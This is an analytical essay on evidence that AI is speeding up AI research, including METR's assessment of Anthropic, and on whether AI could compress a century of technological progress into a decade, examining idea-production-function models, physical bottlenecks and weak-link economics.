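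The most direct evidence on whether AI already speeds up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully autonomously, although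 Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

The published part of the case is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4 (also reported in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The result also depends heavily on the starting point. In Anthropic's estimates from earlier in 2026, growth sped up 1.9-fold if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3-fold if it began with the later Opus 4.6.

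Models that Anthropic has not released strengthen the case. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone would fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the unreleased ones do not. Outsiders cannot check the rest, including the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

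If METR is right, AI must be helping individual researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026) estimates the effect in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers' thinking is about half of the input to algorithms and experiments are the other half, so researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, raises this to about ten times because the easiest improvements have already been made. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

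Cotra's calculation assumes an elasticity of 1, and METR's result is some evidence against a much lower one. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited thinking could have made algorithms improve at most about twice as fast.

A small experiment supports the idea that newer models make researchers faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But this was a pilot on one task with an easily measured goal.

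None of this evidence measures r. The doubled pace could be the start of a feedback loop or a one-off gain from better tools, and Anthropic's growing supply of chips may also have contributed. The evidence does suggest that part of the eightfold speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's model is arriving before full automation, as they warned it might.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4%. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will do better in 2027 with AI researchers alone than with the best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate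 all white-collar work before 2028, which would amount to parity in the demanding sense.

These forecasts depend on AI being the cause of the faster pace, but the rapid growth of reinforcement learning could also explain it. A new training method can bring rapid gains while developers move computing power into it. If its share of training compute rises from 1% to 50%, the method gets fifty times as much compute even if the total stays the same, but after that its share can at most double. METR is confident that faster growth in total training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that does not rule out a shift within the total. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. A boost from reinforcement learning should fade within a year or two, while a feedback loop should keep strengthening.

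### Two scenarios for the decade after parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not need to settle whether AI would keep speeding up its own development, because only the more aggressive of their two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human researchers includes such a self-sustaining loop. In that scenario, AI also matches human researchers early, while training runs can still grow. The last row of the table uses the weaker rule for how much training gains reduce the compute needed to run each copy of an AI.

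| Growth over ten years | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | none | 10<sup>3</sup> (2x a year) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10<sup>4</sup> (2.5x a year) | 10<sup>7</sup> (5x a year) |
| Inference compute | 10<sup>3</sup> (2x a year) | 10<sup>4</sup> (2.5x a year) |
| AI research effort | 10<sup>7</sup> (5x a year) | 10<sup>14</sup> (25x a year) |
| AI research effort, weaker rule | 10<sup>5</sup> (3.2x a year) | 10<sup>9</sup> (7.9x a year) |

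When MacAskill and Moorhouse sum up the argument, they give the conservative figure as "ten billion-fold", which is a thousand times too high. Their table correctly gives ten million (10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup>).

The aggressive scenario requires algorithms to improve by seven orders of magnitude, which is near the low end of the headroom that Davidson and Houlden estimate. The conservative scenario also requires algorithms to keep improving. In it, AI research effort doubles 2.3 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 1.3 times, so r has to be about 1.3/2.3, or 0.57. Roughly five-sixths of Davidson and Houlden's distribution for r lies above that value. If r were only 0.4, the bottom of their range, and inference compute still doubled every year, AI research effort would grow 3.2x a year, the same rate as under the weaker rule, or about 100,000-fold over the decade. That is ten times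 the growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse require after allowing for physical limits, while their own conservative figure is a thousand times that requirement.

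## From more research effort to faster technological progress

To turn research effort into technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics, the idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × S<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

A is the level of technology, measured by TFP, S is total research effort, and α is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. At their value of 0.75, a hundred times as much research effort makes progress only about 30 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. At 2.4, each doubling of the level of technology cuts the growth that a given research effort produces by about 80%.

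Both values come from work published in 2020 by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They estimated that the effective number of researchers had risen about 20-fold since 1930 while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank EIG, describes the same pattern in the United States, where the share of inventors in the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 but productivity growth lagged.

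This history mainly determines the ratio of the two exponents, λ/β, which is about 0.31. When research effort grows steadily, technology eventually grows about 0.31 times as fast, so 4% annual growth in research effort gives the normal 1.25% annual growth in TFP. The value of λ itself is an assumption, because the data make it hard to distinguish duplicated work from ideas becoming harder to find.

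### How much research effort a century takes

MacAskill and Moorhouse derive their 600-fold requirement in two steps. Research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10<sup>1/0.75</sup>, or 21.5, for technology to immediately improve ten times as fast. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40% a year, which they take to be ten times the usual rate. Ten years of 40% growth multiply effort by 29, and 21.5 × 29 is about 620.

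This is slightly too low. In logarithmic terms, growth of 40% a year is only 8.6 times as fast as growth of 4%, so progress slows during the decade and adds up to about 90 years' worth. A full century of progress would take about 1,100 times as much effort.

The initial jump is also unrealistic, because AI research effort would grow steadily from parity. If total effort grows at a constant logarithmic rate g for T years, the equation has an exact solution:

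(A<sub>T</sub>/A<sub>0</sub>)<sup>β</sup> = 1 + β × 0.0125 × (e<sup>λgT</sup> − 1)/(λg)

A century of progress in ten years requires A to rise about 3.5-fold. Solving for g shows that research effort would have to grow 2.2x a year, or about 2,700-fold over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that steady growth would have to be faster than their two-step path implies, but they put it at around 2x a year, which would give only 82 years of progress.

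In the conservative scenario, where AI research effort grows 5x a year, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that TFP rises around 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of normal progress. The same solution gives exact figures of 33-fold and 280 years. They probably got higher figures because they calculated in yearly steps, since using the research effort at the end of each year gives 49-fold.

The choice of λ has a modest effect if λ/β is held constant. The conservative scenario then yields about 220 years of progress at a λ of 0.5 and 310 at a λ of 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research suggesting that the right value for AI is closer to 1. Some of the apparent duplication of effort among human researchers may instead be a fall in average ability as the profession grows, which would not happen with copies of an AI model.

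By the end of the decade in the conservative scenario, however, TFP would be growing 65% a year. Making use of technology that improved so quickly would require continually rebuilding the economy. The equation doesn't account for this rebuilding, or for the parts of research other than thinking.

### How well thinking can replace experiments

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the equation to include physical inputs, meaning laboratory equipment and manual work. They replace S with C<sup>0.7</sup> × P<sup>0.3</sup>, where C is thinking and P is physical inputs. The 70/30 split comes from American data on how much research spending goes on labour. Even if physical inputs do not grow, the conservative scenario yields about 170 years of progress.

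"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" allows a factor of ten for physical limits, which raises its requirement to a 10,000-fold increase in research effort. That allowance is too small for the version of the model with steady growth and fixed physical inputs, where a century of progress in a decade takes 78,000 times as much thinking. AI research effort still grows far more than this in the conservative scenario, by a factor of ten million. But it grows only 100,000-fold, barely more than required, under the weaker assumption about how much training gains reduce the compute needed to run each copy.

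The form C<sup>0.7</sup> × P<sup>0.3</sup> also has an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. At an elasticity below 1, a shortage of experiments limits total research input however much thinking AI supplies. If the elasticity is 0.5 and physical inputs stay fixed, the limit is 3.3 times the present level. The table shows how many years of normal progress would fit into the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not give these totals, which come from solving the equation with their parameters and fixed physical inputs.

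| Elasticity between thinking and physical inputs | AI research effort grows 5x a year (conservative scenario) | 3.2x a year (same scenario, weaker rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking is the only input | 280 years | 180 years |
| 1 | 170 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 17 |

In the conservative scenario, a century of progress requires an elasticity of about 0.9 or higher. At low elasticities, faster growth in AI hardly helps, and progress depends mainly on how fast laboratories, instruments and robots multiply. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited thinking from the first day would produce less than 19 years of progress. To reach a century at that elasticity, physical inputs would have to grow about 1.9x a year, or more than 600-fold over the decade.

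Nobody has measured this elasticity for research as a whole. The closest estimates are for the wider economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour, and uses 0.3 between the tasks that make up production. Research may be more flexible, because scientists can redesign their methods when one input becomes cheap. The speed-up at Anthropic is some evidence against an elasticity far below 1 in AI research, but AI experiments run on computers, without the lab equipment or patients that many other fields need.

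Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Phil Trammell, an economist, suggested a way to model this, which MacAskill and Moorhouse include in another footnote. A growing number of AI researchers would first do the work that they can divide among themselves, and eventually almost nothing would be left except waiting. The growth rate of technology then rises with the logarithm of research effort:

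growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

θ is a constant, and S is scaled so that the first extra researchers are as useful as in the original equation. Multiplying research effort by ten million makes technology grow 13 times as fast, which is just above the required tenfold. But technology reaches that speed only at the end of the decade. The average is about seven times the normal rate, so the decade yields 70 years of progress.

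Trammell's version also leaves out the tendency for ideas to get harder to find. Restoring the original β of 2.4 reduces the total to just under 40 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that in this model the case "no longer seems clear". This is a significant concession to leave in a footnote, since their main text describes the growth in AI research effort as orders of magnitude more than a century of progress requires.

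### Replies to the physical objection

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply first that overall progress is an average across fields, so it is not limited to the rate of the slowest ones. If, as in the table, fields that need only thinking advance by 280 years and the rest by 18, the first group has to make up just under a third of the economy's technology for the average to reach a century.

That sum works only if the fast fields keep their share of the economy, which they tend to lose as their products become cheap. Suppose a third of the economy became infinitely productive, and the elasticity of substitution between it and the rest were 0.5. Total output would rise by half, equivalent to 33 years of normal progress. Adding the other fields' 18 years gives a ceiling of about 50 years, however fast the leading fields advance.

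Their second reply is that AI would make far better use of each experiment. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most informative ones and analysing the results. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, at first by moving people into experimental work under AI direction and later by using robots. This is plausible, so the assumption of fixed physical inputs is too pessimistic. But each experiment can yield only so much information, and robots and laboratories take time to build.

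Simulation could replace some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has predicted more than 200 million structures. In some ways, this matches work that would have taken millions of researcher-years with laboratory methods. They add in a footnote that AlphaFold misses details that laboratory methods reveal and that matter for how drugs work. AlphaFold also learned from structures that scientists had determined by experiment, so it doesn't show that simulation can work without many earlier measurements.

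MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI researchers to have advantages that no human has, such as expertise in many fields at once and the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes to spend on one problem. These would help them find connections that specialists miss. But these advantages increase the supply of thinking, which research already has too much of if the elasticity of substitution between thinking and other inputs is low.

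### Weak links

Economists have developed the objection furthest in "weak link" models, in which output depends most on the tasks that go worst. Jones, the leading proponent, also helped estimate the exponents that MacAskill and Moorhouse use. The disagreement is therefore not about whether more research effort produces more ideas, or how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at all the cognitive work that people could do remotely, which they take to be a third of GDP. GDP would rise by less than a fifth at their preferred elasticity of substitution of 0.3, by half at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its original level at 0.75. The calculation leaves out any effect on the discovery of new ideas, so it can't show whether research would speed up.

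Jones and Tonetti's full model includes research. Better machines take over more tasks, which speeds up the discovery of ideas, which improves the machines. In the model, if automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

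Even in the fast version, annual TFP growth does not reach the 13% that a century in a decade requires until after 2040. But Jones and Tonetti base both versions on past automation, whereas the "century in a decade" argument starts from AI that can already do almost all of the thinking in research. Their model is most useful here for its mechanism. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test, and that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Parity in the demanding sense would remove the cognitive weak links but leave the physical ones.

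Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to disagreement about bottlenecks. The timing of automation also matters. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor cites growth of 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, apparently from a later draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper, but predicts at least 30% because automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

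Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised a different objection in 2025. They argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, and a smaller part from automating research. Broad automation would relieve the physical bottleneck by supplying the technicians, builders and equipment that laboratories need. But the century of progress could then begin only once there were capable robots as well as capable AI researchers.

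New technology also has to be used before it can raise TFP. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They say that AI company leaders who predict a century of progress in a few years often ignore such limits. A fixed delay in adoption would only postpone the century of progress, but if companies and regulators can absorb only a certain number of new technologies each year, discoveries will pile up unused.

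Kapoor and colleagues do not treat these limits as permanent. They ask whether computer simulation and better regulatory processes could speed up drug testing, where clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Such reforms would effectively raise the elasticity, and governments could start on them before AI reaches parity.

### Early signs from science and the economy

AI has not reached parity, so recent events cannot test the prediction, but they do show which parts of research speed up first. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of AI speeding up research: AlphaFold, AI coding tools, and the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. All three come from work done mostly on computers.

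Medicine moves much more slowly. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, has been in clinical trials for years. Many trials can run at the same time, so their length alone does not limit the number of new drugs. But if each trial takes three or four years and has to build on the last, only two or three fit in a decade.

Zitnik (2026) explains the contrast in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. In mathematics, AI can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions because checking them takes almost no time or money. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. So mathematics is close to the top row of the table, where thinking is the only input, while much of medicine is further down.

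Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI (*AI in Science*, 2026). Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, according to an interview with Codreanu (Gamble, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026). Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and validation.

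However, a growing backlog of ideas does not reveal the elasticity, because ideas would pile up whenever they became easier to produce than to test, even at an elasticity of 1. A more informative measure would be whether each experiment now yields more because researchers choose it from a longer and better list. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that reading and writing account for more than half of scientists' use of ChatGPT for research. Much of the time saved so far may therefore have little to do with experiments.

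A result like the one on the Navier–Stokes problem would hardly affect measured TFP. A proof has no market price, and statisticians usually value research at what it costs, so a proof that would once have taken decades of work but now takes little adds hardly anything to measured output. Because the exponents in the idea production function come from TFP data, the calculation can't be used to estimate how much research effort a century's worth of mathematical progress would take.

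AI's effect on productivity across the economy is still hard to see. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, find that the effect appears small and that the recent rise in American productivity growth probably has older causes. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, calls the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the effect of the stock market boom is included. These gains come from higher spending rather than better technology.

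The idea production function would predict only a small increase in the pace of technological progress at this stage. If every researcher saved seven hours of a 40-hour week and spent them on more research, total research effort would rise by about a fifth. TFP growth would then rise from 1.25% to about 1.4% a year, too small a change to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.
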